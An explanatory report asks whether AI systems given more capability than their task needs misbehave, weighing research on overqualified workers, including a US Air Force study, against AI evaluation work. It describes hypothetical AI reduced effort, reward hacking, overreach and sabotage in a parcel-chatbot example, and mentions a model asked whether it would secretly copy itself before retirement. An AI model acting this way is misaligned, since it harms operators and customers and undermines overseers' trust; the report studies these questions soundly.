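# Does giving an AI system more capability than its task needs make it misbehave?

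## What surplus capability, pressure and misbehaviour mean

Suppose a parcel company uses one of the most capable language models only to answer questions about deliveries on its help page. The model can also write software and work through graduate mathematics, which the job doesn't require. Organisational psychologists would call a human employee in this position overqualified, and some studies have found that overqualified workers break more rules. Does having far more ability than its task needs also make an AI system more likely to misbehave, and is the evidence about workers any guide? The answer depends on how one measures the spare ability, what makes misbehaviour attractive rather than just possible, and what counts as misbehaviour.

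A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The parcel example resembles a real service. In October 2026 the carrier Chronopost opened its services inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, so that customers can track a parcel, find a pick-up point or estimate the price of a shipment (Boero, 2026). Customers can still use ChatGPT for any other subject, whereas in a narrow deployment the company confines the model to one job. It often does this by placing standing instructions ahead of each customer's message, such as to answer questions about deliveries and decline all others.

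Confining a system in this way does not remove its other abilities. The restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot, Pepper, runs on a conversation system called Amelia, not on ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers found Pepper would also answer complex coding questions and write new Python code. Any customer could therefore use an ability that has nothing to do with ordering food.

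A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the scaffold as the layer between the model and the outside world. The parcel model becomes an agent once the company connects it to the booking system. Suppose a customer writes that she will be away on Thursday. The scaffold passes her message and the parcel's record to the model, and the model writes a command to change the date. The scaffold then executes the command and returns the result, which the model puts into a reply.

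### Ability minus demand

The task demand, D, is the level of ability needed to do a task properly. If C is the ability of the worker or AI system, the capability surplus is the difference between the two:

S = C − D

Researchers who evaluate AI systems already use a similar quantity. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimate a system's chance of success on a test item from a margin they call "capability minus demand". Their example is a high-jumper. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict she will fail at three.

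The usual formula for such predictions, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take as their starting point, comes from the theory of educational testing. In the notation used here, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply success rises as ability overtakes demand. With a = 1, a system with no surplus succeeds half the time, and a surplus of 2 lifts that to 88 per cent. Going from a surplus of 4 to one of 6 moves it only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. Past a certain point, then, extra surplus does almost nothing for success at the task, and the formula has no term at all for how the system behaves along the way.

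Behaviour has to be measured separately from capability. Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, a model may be able to explain how to develop a bioweapon and still decline. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built deliberately easy tests to measure propensities, because a system's answers reflect its tendencies more directly when ability does not limit the result, as is the case with a large capability surplus.

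Writing C as a single number hides differences between abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems could answer expert-level science questions and yet struggle to count the objects in an image. Similarly, the parcel model might write excellent code and still misread a photograph of a torn label. An example from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, shows how averaging across abilities can make S misleading. A system has levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities, and a task demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0). Zhou and colleagues predict that the system will fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has level 2. The task uses only the second and third abilities, and subtracting its demands from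 the system's levels gives −2 and +3. The average is +0.5, so a single averaged figure would show a surplus for a task the system is predicted to fail. Prunty and colleagues handle this with an adjustable setting that runs from plain averaging, where a strength makes up for a weakness, to a rule under which the weakest required ability decides the outcome. S is a rough summary, and it is safest to use where the system's ability exceeds the task's demand on every skill required.

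Permission surplus is separate from capability surplus. It means access, tools or authority beyond what the task needs. For example, a model that only answers parcel-tracking questions needs to read tracking records. If the company also lets it issue refunds and edit customer accounts, it has a permission surplus, and a much weaker model with the same access would have the same surplus. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly separates "intrinsic" factors, which are a system's capabilities and propensities, from extrinsic ones, such as its permissions and the setting in which people use it.

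Having a surplus also differs from believing that one has it. *Underused capability and burnout* (Cui, Sun and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes objective overqualification, which an outsider assesses by comparing a person's qualifications with the job's requirements, from perceived overqualification, which is the worker's own belief that their education, skills and experience exceed those requirements. *Person–Job Misfit* points out that people judge their present job against a former one or against what their coworkers do. Two clerks with the same degree at neighbouring desks can therefore disagree about whether they are overqualified. Cui and colleagues add that the same surplus may feel like a resource in a role that offers discretion and recognition, and like a threat in one that does not. Recent research on workers has tended to measure the belief. S refers to the ability itself, and an AI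 system could have a very large S without any belief about it.

### Pressure, opportunity and four kinds of misbehaviour

Pressure is anything that makes misbehaviour more attractive to the agent. Opportunity is the range of misbehaviour the agent is able to carry out. If the parcel company scores its model on how quickly conversations end, it creates pressure. Boredom or resentment would also be pressure, if a model had anything like them. Giving the model write access to the refund system creates opportunity.

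Criminology has long distinguished motive from capability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) bases its scheme for assessing AI systems on the criminological principle that harmful behaviour arises when a harmful motive, the capability to act on it and absent or ineffective control come together. Pressure belongs with motive. Ability and permissions together create opportunity, and gaps in supervision leave it open. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI systems, makes the same distinction for the extreme case of people losing control of an AI system, which would require the system to have both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to that end.

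Surplus ability could lead to misbehaviour in two ways. It could create pressure, much as an underused employee may grow resentful. It could also make misbehaviour easier to get away with, as it does for a cleverer employee, even one who feels no resentment.

This report discusses four kinds of misbehaviour. Reduced effort means doing a task worse than the system could and worse than the task requires, as when the parcel model replies that a package is on its way without looking up the number. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. If the company grades the model on complaints resolved, the model might mark complaints as resolved while the parcels are still lost. Overreach means acting outside the scope of the assigned task, such as using a staff password found in a customer's file to correct an address nobody asked it to correct. Deliberate sabotage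 means acting with the aim of causing harm, such as sending customers to the wrong depot to damage the company.

Of the four kinds of misbehaviour, only sabotage requires an intent to harm. An assistant can overreach because it is too eager to solve the customer's problem, and reward hacking can come from a scoring rule that rewarded the wrong thing. Honest errors are not misbehaviour in any of these senses. A model that garbles a long tracking number because it handles digits badly has too little ability at that task, even if it has surplus capability elsewhere. The nearest human category is counterproductive work behaviour, meaning voluntary acts that harm an employer or colleagues, such as theft, lateness, bullying or deliberately poor work. It matches only loosely, because overreach by an overeager assistant doesn't clearly fit and a chatbot can't be late in the way a clerk can.

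An outburst also doesn't show which kind of conduct it is, or whether any pressure lies behind it. In January 2024, the chatbot of the delivery company DPD called itself useless, wrote an elaborate poem about its shortcomings and said that it worked for the worst delivery firm in the world. It did so in response to a customer's queries, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, and those queries may have been the only cause of the contempt it expressed.

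### Why the gap is hard to isolate

If a system has an ability of 80 on an invented scale and its job demands 50, its surplus is 30. A researcher testing whether more surplus causes more misbehaviour can raise the surplus to 40 by using a stronger system or an easier job.

| Arrangement | C | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Stronger system, same job | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Same system, easier job | 80 | 40 | 40 |
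| Stronger system, harder job | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Testing a stronger system, or giving the original system an easier job, doesn't on its own isolate the effect of the gap between a system's capability and what its job needs. Any extra misbehaviour by the stronger system may be due entirely to its greater ability, since a system at 90 may spot loopholes that one at 80 would miss in any job. The original system may misbehave more in the easier job because of the work itself, which is often repetitive and perhaps not closely checked.

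Better measurement will not get round this, because C and D between them fix S completely. Nobody can hold both still and let the gap vary. Organisational researchers met the same difficulty when they studied the fit between people and jobs, and Edwards (2001), in *Ten Difference Score Myths*, argued that they should stop analysing the gap as if it were a thing in itself. His remedy is to enter the two components separately and treat the gap as a hypothesis about their effects. In its simplest form, with M for the amount of misbehaviour,

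M = b₀ + b₁C + b₂D

If the gap is all that matters, one more point of ability must have the same effect as one point less of demand, so that b₁ = −b₂. If ability does all the work, b₂ is zero. The last row of the table gives a further check, because a pure gap effect predicts no change there from the starting point. (Edwards adds squared terms and a product term, to allow for effects that bend.)

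A difference between two measures can correlate with an outcome even when only one of the measures is related to it. Studies of "met expectations" used to subtract what people had expected of a job from what they experienced, and often found that the difference correlated with job satisfaction. When other researchers entered expectations and experience as separate variables, satisfaction was related to what people experienced, whatever they had expected, as Edwards recounts.

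Questionnaires on perceived overqualification ask people to judge the gap themselves, but this only leaves the subtraction to the respondent, and people do not subtract very accurately. Edwards reanalysed a survey in which workers had rated how much they had of 13 job features, how much they wanted, and the discrepancy between the two. The reported discrepancy weighted the two amounts equally and in opposite directions for only five of the 13 features, and the amounts typically explained about 28 per cent of the variation in it.

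Whether overqualification appears to raise or lower wages depends on the comparison. *Educational Mismatches and Skills* (2014) summarises research finding that overqualified people earn less than equally educated people whose jobs match their schooling, but more than people in equivalent jobs who have only the schooling required.

The two surpluses of 40 in the table are equal as differences but not as ratios. The ratio of 90 to 50 is 1.8, and the ratio of 80 to 40 is 2. The model that Prunty and colleagues use works with logarithms, so its results depend on the ratio.

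### The argument to be tested

The case for expecting trouble from an overqualified AI system, by analogy with workers, needs four premises.

1. Surplus ability raises misconduct in workers.
2. It does so through some mechanism, such as boredom or resentment.
3. AI systems have that mechanism or a functional equivalent, meaning a state that plays the same part in producing behaviour, whether or not the system feels anything.
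4. In AI systems the mechanism affects conduct, and not only stated attitudes.

The analogy fails if any one of them is false. Even if it fails, capable systems might still misbehave in dull jobs for reasons that no worker shares.

The premise about conduct needs its own evidence because it is easier to ask a model how it would behave than to observe its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast a model that reads a few sentences about its coming retirement, and is then asked whether it would secretly copy itself, with an agent that would have to find the same fact among lunch plans, emails and file listings and then act on it. The two cases differ in both inputs and available actions. They regard it as an open empirical question whether the model's answers carry over to the agent, and they doubt it. If the parcel model wrote that tracking queries bored it, that would be evidence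 about what it writes, but researchers would still need to check whether it looked up fewer tracking numbers.

A rival claim needs none of the four premises. On this view, surplus capability matters only because a more capable system can find more loopholes and use more tools, and grievance plays no part. If so, moving the same system to simpler work with the same access should leave its conduct much the same, since its ability and permissions haven't changed. If unused ability itself creates pressure, the system should behave worse after the move. A test that could distinguish the two accounts would need simpler work that is no more repetitive and no more loosely supervised than the harder work.

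## Whether surplus ability makes workers misbehave

The first premise, that surplus ability raises misconduct in workers, rests mostly on questionnaires. Researchers ask employees whether they have more education, skill and experience than their job requires, collect reports of how they behave, and find a modest correlation between the two. But the questionnaires measure workers' beliefs about their surplus ability, and they can't show whether the surplus or the misconduct came first. A study of US Air Force recruits provides much stronger evidence of causation, because the week in which recruits happened to finish basic training helped determine how demanding a job they got.

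### What the questionnaires measure

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) give sample items from five questionnaires on perceived overqualification in *I am gifted! Perceived overqualification and its influence on employees*. A nine-item scale by Maynard and colleagues includes the statements that the job requires less education than the worker has and that someone with less experience could do it well. Workers rate how strongly they agree with each statement, and their score is their average answer.

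Those two statements are about the gap between worker and job, but some items in other scales are about other things. On a scale by Johnson and Johnson, workers who agree that their duties hardly change from day to day score as more overqualified, although a person can be perfectly matched to a repetitive job. Fine and Nevo ask workers whether they are cleverer than most people who do the same work, so vanity can raise their scores. A scale by Sánchez-Cardona and colleagues includes an item about feeling useless at work because one can't use one's talents. Anyone who agrees with that has already expressed dissatisfaction, so part of any correlation between this scale and job dissatisfaction comes from the wording.

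Some surveys use a simpler measure of overqualification. *Job attributes affect the relationship between perceived overqualification and retention* uses data on 826 Polish graduates aged 25 to 45 and identifies the overqualified by their disagreement with two statements: that the job suited them because it used their skills and experience, and that it suited them because it used their knowledge and education. A trained biologist who runs a busy hotel could disagree with both, even if the job demands all her ability.

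The scales still have some use. Han, Peng and Bai (2025), in *Validation of the Scale of Perceived Overqualification (SPOQ) in the Chinese Context*, found that scores on a Chinese version of one scale correlated with job-related and career-related variables as a sound measure's should. This is good evidence that the scale measures a belief that workers really hold, whether or not the belief is true.

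### How strong the link is

Three meta-analyses pool the results of the surveys. One of them, *Who thinks they're a big fish in a small pond* (Harari, Manapragada and Viswesvaran, 2017), covered 25 years of research. Hellegaard (2017), describing its results for Florida Atlantic University, wrote that workers who feel overqualified are likely to be dissatisfied with the job, uncommitted to the organisation and under psychological strain.

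Yang and Li (2021), in *The relationship between perceived overqualification and individual performance and mediating mechanisms*, combined 383 studies covering 575,061 people. Perceived overqualification had a correlation of −0.33 with job satisfaction, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Its correlation with counterproductive work behaviour was 0.22, based on only 21 of the studies and 6,420 people. Its correlation with performance of the job's own tasks was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

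Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Capable Fish or Deficient Ponds?*, pooled 251 samples with 87,229 employees and got the same 0.22 for counterproductive behaviour. Their figure was −0.31 for well-being at work, which covers both satisfaction and health, and 0.002 for task performance. The match with the earlier analysis is weaker support than it seems, because Liao and Zhang's team searched the reference lists of both previous meta-analyses and so probably counted many of the same studies again.

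Both teams adjusted the raw correlations for random error in the questionnaires, which drags a correlation towards zero. The usual correction is

ρ = r / √(R₁ × R₂)

where r is the raw correlation and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, with 1 meaning no random error at all. For counterproductive behaviour the adjustment moved Yang and Li's figure from 0.19 to 0.22. It does nothing about errors that the two measures share, such as a bad mood that colours every answer.

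A correlation of 0.22 means that perceived overqualification is associated with about 5 per cent of the variation in counterproductive behaviour (0.22 squared is 0.048). Suppose a workforce is divided into halves by how overqualified people feel, and again by how much they misbehave. If both measures follow bell curves, about 57 per cent of those who feel more overqualified will be in the worse-behaved half, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. An employer who used the questionnaire to predict which workers were in that half would do only a little better than by tossing a coin.

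The correlation varies widely between workplaces. Yang and Li estimate that its true value lies between 0.01 and 0.43 in most settings, so in some workplaces perceived overqualification has almost no relationship with counterproductive behaviour. They also compared perceived overqualification, which is only one kind of poor fit, with two broader measures: how well workers fit the job and how well they fit the organisation. Together the three measures accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in counterproductive behaviour. Job fit accounted for 78 per cent of that explained variation, and perceived overqualification for 7 per cent.

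### Other explanations for the correlation

In many of these surveys, the same worker reports both her overqualification and her misbehavior. Someone who has just argued with her manager may rate the job as beneath her and also admit to more slacking than she would have a week earlier. Liao and colleagues looked at a group of attitudes that included commitment and a sense of fit. Their correlation with perceived overqualification was −0.37 when workers answered everything at once and −0.20 when the questions were spread out over time. The correlation also varied by questionnaire, averaging −0.33 in studies using Maynard's scale and −0.16 in those using Johnson and Johnson's.

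They found no significant difference between single-source and multi-source studies in the link with counterproductive behaviour. This is weak evidence against the idea that self-report creates the whole link, because a study counted as multi-source if any one of its measures came from someone other than the worker. Even in those studies, workers could still be the only people reporting their own misconduct.

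Temperament is harder to rule out. People prone to anger, worry and pessimism might both look down on their jobs and behave badly in them. Asking the questions at different times doesn't rule this out, because temperament persists. *Person–Job Misfit*, for instance, surveyed 317 textile workers in three waves and found that those who felt overqualified reported more counterproductive behaviour, but temperament could still explain both.

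If temperament is the only thing connecting two measures, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with temperament. To produce the entire correlation of 0.22, temperament would need a correlation of about 0.47 with each measure, which is high. A more modest correlation of 0.3 with each would produce only 0.09. So temperament could plausibly explain a good part of the link and still leave some of it unexplained.

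The correlation may also reflect how people came to be in their jobs. A gifted employee whom three firms have dismissed for misconduct may be able to find work only below his ability, in which case the misconduct produced the surplus. Someone who could manage a department may instead prefer to stack shelves because it leaves her evenings free, and she may be the most dependable person in the shop. A survey includes both kinds of worker, so one can't tell from the correlation alone whether it overstates or understates the effect of surplus ability.

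### Belief and measured surplus

Perceived overqualification would be a fair stand-in for surplus capability if workers accurately judged the gap between their ability and what their job needs. *Anger or pride?*, which reviews earlier findings, reports that perceived and actual overqualification are related, but that researchers generally regard the perception as the better predictor of what people feel and do. *Breaking the rules, not the law* (Fine and Edward, 2017) measured overqualification both objectively and by self-report. Objective overqualification was associated with perceived overqualification, which was associated with minor misconduct and misconduct directed at the organisation, but not with serious misconduct or misconduct directed at other people.

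If surplus ability affects misconduct only through the belief, its correlation with misconduct will be weaker than either of the correlations that link them. Suppose measured surplus correlates with the belief at 0.3 (an invented figure), and the belief correlates with misconduct at 0.22. The correlation between surplus and misconduct is then 0.3 × 0.22, or 0.066. That accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in misconduct, and few surveys are large enough to detect it reliably.

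The weak link between workers' beliefs about their surplus ability and outside measures of it doesn't prove that workers misjudge themselves. Cui and colleagues point out that job requirements vary so much, and are so hard to quantify, that an outside measure may miss what a particular person's work is like. Two clerks with the same title and diploma can do very different work. The mismatch therefore comes partly from researchers' error and partly from workers' error, and the surveys offer no good way to separate the two.

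### How the Air Force study works

Cullen, Dahl and De Thorpe (2025), in *Job Mismatch and Early Career Success*, used administrative records rather than workers' beliefs about whether they were overqualified. The data include 90,543 people who enlisted in the US Air Force in fiscal years 2002 to 2006 and trained for 134 different jobs, among them aerospace mechanic and radar technician. The records span up to five years for some outcomes.

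The study measures ability with the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, which combines two mathematics sections with two verbal ones and ranks each recruit by percentile in the national population. It measures a job's demand by the average percentile of the people who hold it, excluding the recruit's own intake. In a job whose holders average the 65th percentile, a recruit at the 80th has an ability surplus of 15 points, and one at the 55th has a deficit of 10. About 47 per cent of recruits had a surplus, averaging 11 points.

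The Air Force measure compares people's ability with that of their colleagues in the same job, while the capability surplus S compares ability with what a task needs. If everyone in a job could do far harder work, their average surplus by the Air Force measure would still be about zero. The study is therefore weaker evidence about a whole workforce with ability to spare.

The Air Force assigns jobs based partly on test scores and openings and partly on recruits' preferences. Recruits list about ten jobs they would like, along with a broad career field. A high scorer in an easy job may therefore have wanted that job, and this kind of self-selection is what makes the surveys unreliable. To avoid the problem, Cullen and colleagues worked out which job each recruit would have received if only scores and openings had counted. They took everyone who finished basic training in the same week and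 career field, ranked the recruits by score and the openings by the average score of people in those jobs, and matched the two lists in order from the top.

One of these groups consisted of 78 recruits and 78 openings in electronics. Three recruits tied at the top, at the 95th percentile. The three most demanding openings were two in nuclear forensics, where the average is 92, and one for a weather technician, where it is 82. Recruits who tie share the average of their openings, here 89, so the simulation gives each of the three a surplus of 6 points. In reality, one went into nuclear forensics, one into network integration, and the third into electrical work, where the average is 59. The third recruit's actual surplus of 36 points may reflect a personal wish, whereas the simulated surplus doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

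Economists call a quantity like the simulated surplus an instrument. It shifts the surplus people really get, and for the method to work it must affect their conduct in no other way. Leaving aside refinements, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of surplus = (change in outcome per simulated point) / (change in actual surplus per simulated point)

Each point of simulated surplus was associated with about 0.69 points of real surplus. For example, if ten simulated points were associated with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in some outcome, the estimated effect of ten real points would be 3.4 divided by 0.69, or about 4.9 percentage points.

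The calculation also holds each recruit's own test score constant. In effect it compares two people at the 80th percentile, one of whom finished basic training in a week with plenty of demanding openings while the other faced stronger rivals or an easier set of jobs. Neither had much say in that. (A recruit might behave differently because of the people he trained with, so the researchers also ran the analysis with controls for the average score in the group and the recruit's rank within it. The estimates hardly moved.)

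### What happened to the recruits

The table shows the estimated effects, in percentage points, of a ten-point increase in surplus or deficit. Ten points is roughly one standard deviation of either.

| Outcome | Share of all recruits (%) | Ten more points of surplus | Ten more points of deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished technical training | 94 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Left for poor performance or similar reasons within three years | 14 | +4.9 | −3.9 |
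| Had a criminal incident within three years | 4.4 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| Scored above average on the exam for their own job | 28 | +3.8 | −5.5 |
| Scored above average on general Air Force knowledge | 28 | −5.6 | +3.8 |
| Had perfect performance evaluations | 42 | −7.5 | +3.3 |
| Won promotion at the first attempt | 18 | +4.5 | −6.1 |

(Two of the effects of a deficit, those on finishing training and on evaluations, are too imprecise to tell from zero.)

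The clearest damage was to attrition, which rose by about a third of its usual level with ten points of surplus. Attrition includes people whom the Air Force discharged for disciplinary offences or poor work, but also people who failed physical standards and some who left because of pregnancy or parenthood. It excludes those who reached the end of their term. Higher attrition is a sign that something went wrong between recruit and job, but not always a sign of misconduct.

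Criminal incidents are closer to what the premise is about, since Cullen and colleagues counted only violent and property crime. An increase of 0.8 percentage points on a base of 4.4 per cent is a rise of 19 per cent. Among a thousand recruits, about 52 would have an incident on record after three years instead of 44. Given the standard error, the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 35 per cent.

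This estimate is also fragile. When the researchers assumed that recruits competed for jobs with those who finished up to four weeks earlier or later, the effect fell from 0.8 points to 0.65 and was no longer statistically significant. When they dropped the earliest entrants, whose basic training records are patchier, it fell to 0.15. Dropping the later entrants doubled it to 1.6. The sample without the early entrants is less than half the size of the full one, so the low figure is very uncertain and doesn't contradict the main result. The effect also seems to come from the men (1.2 points, against about zero for women), although the difference between the sexes could be chance. The estimates for attrition held up well in all the same checks on the sample and the job market, ranging from 4.5 to 7 points.

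Fine and Edward's survey linked perceived overqualification only to petty misconduct, whereas measured surplus ability seems to have raised crime among the recruits. Both findings can be right, because serious offences are rare and a survey can easily miss an effect that shows up in the records of the 45,000 recruits used for the three-year crime figure.

Recruits with a larger surplus of ability did better on the exam for their own job but worse on the general exam about Air Force history, organisation and regulations. The Air Force sets a separate exam for each job, and the researchers compared scores within the job, so a recruit in an easier job has weaker rivals and can beat the average without learning any more. Everybody takes the general exam, so being in an easier job gives no such advantage there. Because the comparison is between recruits of equal ability, the lower general score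 suggests that those in easier jobs studied less, which is the closest these records come to showing reduced effort.

Promotion works like the job exam. Recruits compete within their own job for a limited number of places, so someone with a large surplus can earn poorer evaluations and still be promoted. A surplus also made people less likely to reach the stage where they could compete, by 6.8 percentage points on a base of 58 per cent, but those who reached it won promotion often enough to more than make up for those who dropped out. A manager who looked only at promotions would conclude that placing able people in easy jobs had worked very well.

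### People who choose easy jobs

Cullen and colleagues first ran an ordinary regression on the actual assignments, with the same controls for ability and background. In that analysis, a surplus ten points larger was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the share finishing technical training. When they used the simulated assignments as an instrument, with the same data and outcome, the same increase in surplus lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points.

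Their explanation is that the ordinary regression includes the volunteers. A recruit at the 95th percentile who asks for electrical work probably likes it and will finish the course. There are enough such people, with large surpluses and high completion rates, to make surplus look beneficial. The instrumental estimate excludes these volunteers and covers only recruits who got an easier job than people with the same score usually get because of when jobs opened up, and those recruits dropped out more.

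The instrument also gives larger estimates than the ordinary regression for the other outcomes. For three-year attrition, the ordinary regression gives 1.7 points and the instrument gives 4.9. For criminal incidents, the ordinary regression gives 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the instrument gives 0.8. Anyone who ran only the ordinary regression on the Air Force's records would have concluded that surplus ability had little or nothing to do with crime.

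The researchers acknowledge another possible reading. An instrument measures the effect only on people whose job it changed, and those recruits may be unusually sensitive to where they end up, so the ordinary regression might be about right for everyone else. Under either reading, surplus ability is unlikely to do the same harm to everyone who has it. If the volunteers explain the flipped sign, people can have a lot of unused ability and be content as long as they chose the job, and the trouble arises when people get less than they wanted or could reasonably have expected.

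Civilians have much more freedom than Air Force personnel to choose and leave their jobs, so the surveys of civilians probably include a larger share of people who chose easy jobs and are content in them. These people would tend to hide any harm that surplus ability does to the rest. A small correlation in a survey therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on people who end up in easy jobs against their will.

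### Is the surplus to blame?

These results can't be explained by saying that any mismatch is bad for people, because recruits with a deficit behaved better and stayed longer. Ten more points of deficit cut criminal incidents by 46 per cent of their usual level and attrition by 3.9 points, even though these recruits found the work hard and were less likely to finish training on time. A statistical test firmly rejects the hypothesis that surplus and deficit have the same effect on conduct.

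The opposite signs are also a problem for the surplus explanation. Conduct seems to improve across the whole range as jobs get harder. If surplus ability were a special condition, we would expect conduct to worsen once a recruit's ability exceeded the level of the job, and to change little below it. For crime within three years, the data are consistent with a single straight line through both deficit and surplus, though within two years a deficit has a somewhat larger effect than a surplus. A recruit well below his colleagues' average ability behaves better than one slightly below it, though neither has a surplus by this measure.

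The design also can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the job's demands. Because the analysis holds each recruit's own score constant, all the useful variation comes from the demands of the jobs. In the equation from the previous section, M = b₀ + b₁C + b₂D, the study is informative about b₂, the effect of demand on misconduct, which it finds to be negative. A pure gap effect would also require b₁ to be positive and equal in size to b₂, so that abler people in the same job behave worse. Cullen and colleagues treat ability as a background control and don't test this. They acknowledge that their model lets a job's level affect misconduct only through surplus and deficit, an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

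Besides difficulty, the most obvious difference between easy and hard jobs is what they pay in civilian life. Air Force pay depends on rank and step, so two recruits who match on both earn the same whatever their jobs. But most recruits will eventually leave for civilian work. When the researchers matched each military job to its civilian counterpart, ten more points of surplus went with a civilian job that paid about $8,200 a year less, or roughly 10 per cent, while ten more points of deficit went with one that paid about $9,800 more. A recruit who could have learned avionics but repairs air conditioners instead has less reason to study and less to lose by being thrown out, even if the repairs are just as interesting.

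Cullen and colleagues think boredom or resentment explains all or much of the misbehaviour, but they have no direct measure of motivation. Other differences between the jobs could matter too. A recruit in a less demanding job works among lower-scoring colleagues for years, and controlling for the group that finished basic training together doesn't account for that. Some jobs may also leave people with more idle hours, or have supervisors who are quicker to report an offence. The records can't be used to separate these influences from boredom or resentment.

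The premise holds as a causal claim only in a narrower form. In one military service, being steered into a less demanding job made young recruits considerably more likely to leave early and probably somewhat more likely to commit crimes. The surveys extend the pattern to a wide range of ordinary workplaces and to pettier misconduct, but they cover people who feel overqualified, and they don't establish whether that feeling leads to misconduct or the reverse. Neither kind of evidence separates the effect of unused ability from the effects of what usually comes with it. If the recruits were reacting mainly to poorer prospects in civilian life, they would have behaved just as badly in a difficult job that led to equally low pay afterwards.

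## Why overqualified workers misbehave, and which causes an AI system could share

How well the comparison with workers applies to an AI system depends on why surplus ability leads people to misbehave. If the Air Force recruits behaved worse because easier jobs led to lower pay in civilian life, the result may have little bearing on an AI system, which has no later career. If they behaved worse because they were bored, the result may be more relevant. Psychologists and economists offer four main explanations for the misbehavior: resentment, a poor fit with the job, anger, and weak incentives. A fifth account holds instead that spare skill builds confidence and improves people's work.

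### What a sound analogy needs

An overqualified clerk and an overqualified model both have ability to spare and a dull job, but that alone is no reason to expect them to behave alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example of how weak an argument from similarity can be. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

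In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out what a scientific analogy needs to support a conclusion. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes how she laid out an analogy as a table, with the familiar case in one column and the unfamiliar case in the other. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns. Vertical relations connect properties within a column, and Hesse required them to be causal. She also rejected an analogy once researchers had shown that the unfamiliar case lacks an essential property or causal relation of the familiar one.

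Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, thought that Hesse still relied too heavily on similarity. His method is to state the connection in the familiar case as exactly as possible, list the features it depends on, and then check whether the new case is known to lack any of them. In overqualified workers, spare ability is linked to misconduct through an intermediate cause, and each proposed cause depends on different features of the worker.

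Some good analogies began without a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, suggested that it might also share an attraction to pointed metal, and asked for an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this case against Hesse's causal requirement. The comparison with overqualified workers might similarly give us a hypothesis worth testing, but it has much less support than Franklin's analogy had. Perceived overqualification correlates with misconduct at only 0.22, and nobody has a comparable list of relevant properties that workers share with language models.

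### Resentment at getting less than one deserves

Relative deprivation is the resentment people feel when they compare their situation with another and believe they have less than they deserve. Someone with a doctorate who processes invoices compares her job with her old one or with her classmates' jobs. She decides she deserves better and blames her employer. She may then take longer lunches because she feels the firm owes her.

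In *Perceived overqualification and counterproductive work behavior*, Schreurs, Hamstra and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation directly by surveying 181 employees. Those who felt more overqualified also felt more deprived, and those who felt more deprived reported more misconduct. This indirect link between feeling overqualified and misconduct was stronger among ambitious employees, which fits the theory well because ambition raises the standard against which people judge what they have.

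Deprivation explains less when it is tested alongside another explanation. For *Perceived Overqualification and Collectivism Orientation*, Luksyte, Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 852 professional staff at 95 universities in eight countries. They measured deprivation and how well people felt they fitted in with their workgroup. Coworkers also rated how much 190 of the staff helped others and showed initiative.

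Perceived overqualification had a correlation of 0.57 with deprivation, far stronger than its correlation of −0.23 with fit. But once the researchers took fit into account, deprivation had no detectable relationship with either of the behaviours that coworkers rated. It did go with lower engagement and lower life satisfaction, which the staff rated themselves. In this study, then, people who felt they deserved better were unhappier, but their colleagues didn't see them behaving any differently. (The coworkers rated only good behaviour, so the study leaves open whether deprived staff did more harm.)

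An AI system would share this cause only if it had a view of what it deserves and a comparison that made its own treatment look poor. Whether it has such a view is uncertain. A language model has learned ideas about what workers deserve from many texts and can apply them to itself when someone asks, but that doesn't establish that it holds the same standard from one conversation to the next. Most deployments also provide no comparison. The parcel company's model receives a customer's message and a tracking record, with nothing about how anyone treats other models. An operator could easily supply a comparison, though, for instance by telling an agent that others get better terms for the same work.

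Fortune's *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork* reports that Alex Imas, Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers varied how politely a manager spoke to the agents, how equally the agents were rewarded, what was at stake and how heavy the work was. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026) quotes their finding that neither treatment nor compensation made a big difference to the attitudes the models expressed. Grinding, repetitive work did shift some of those attitudes.

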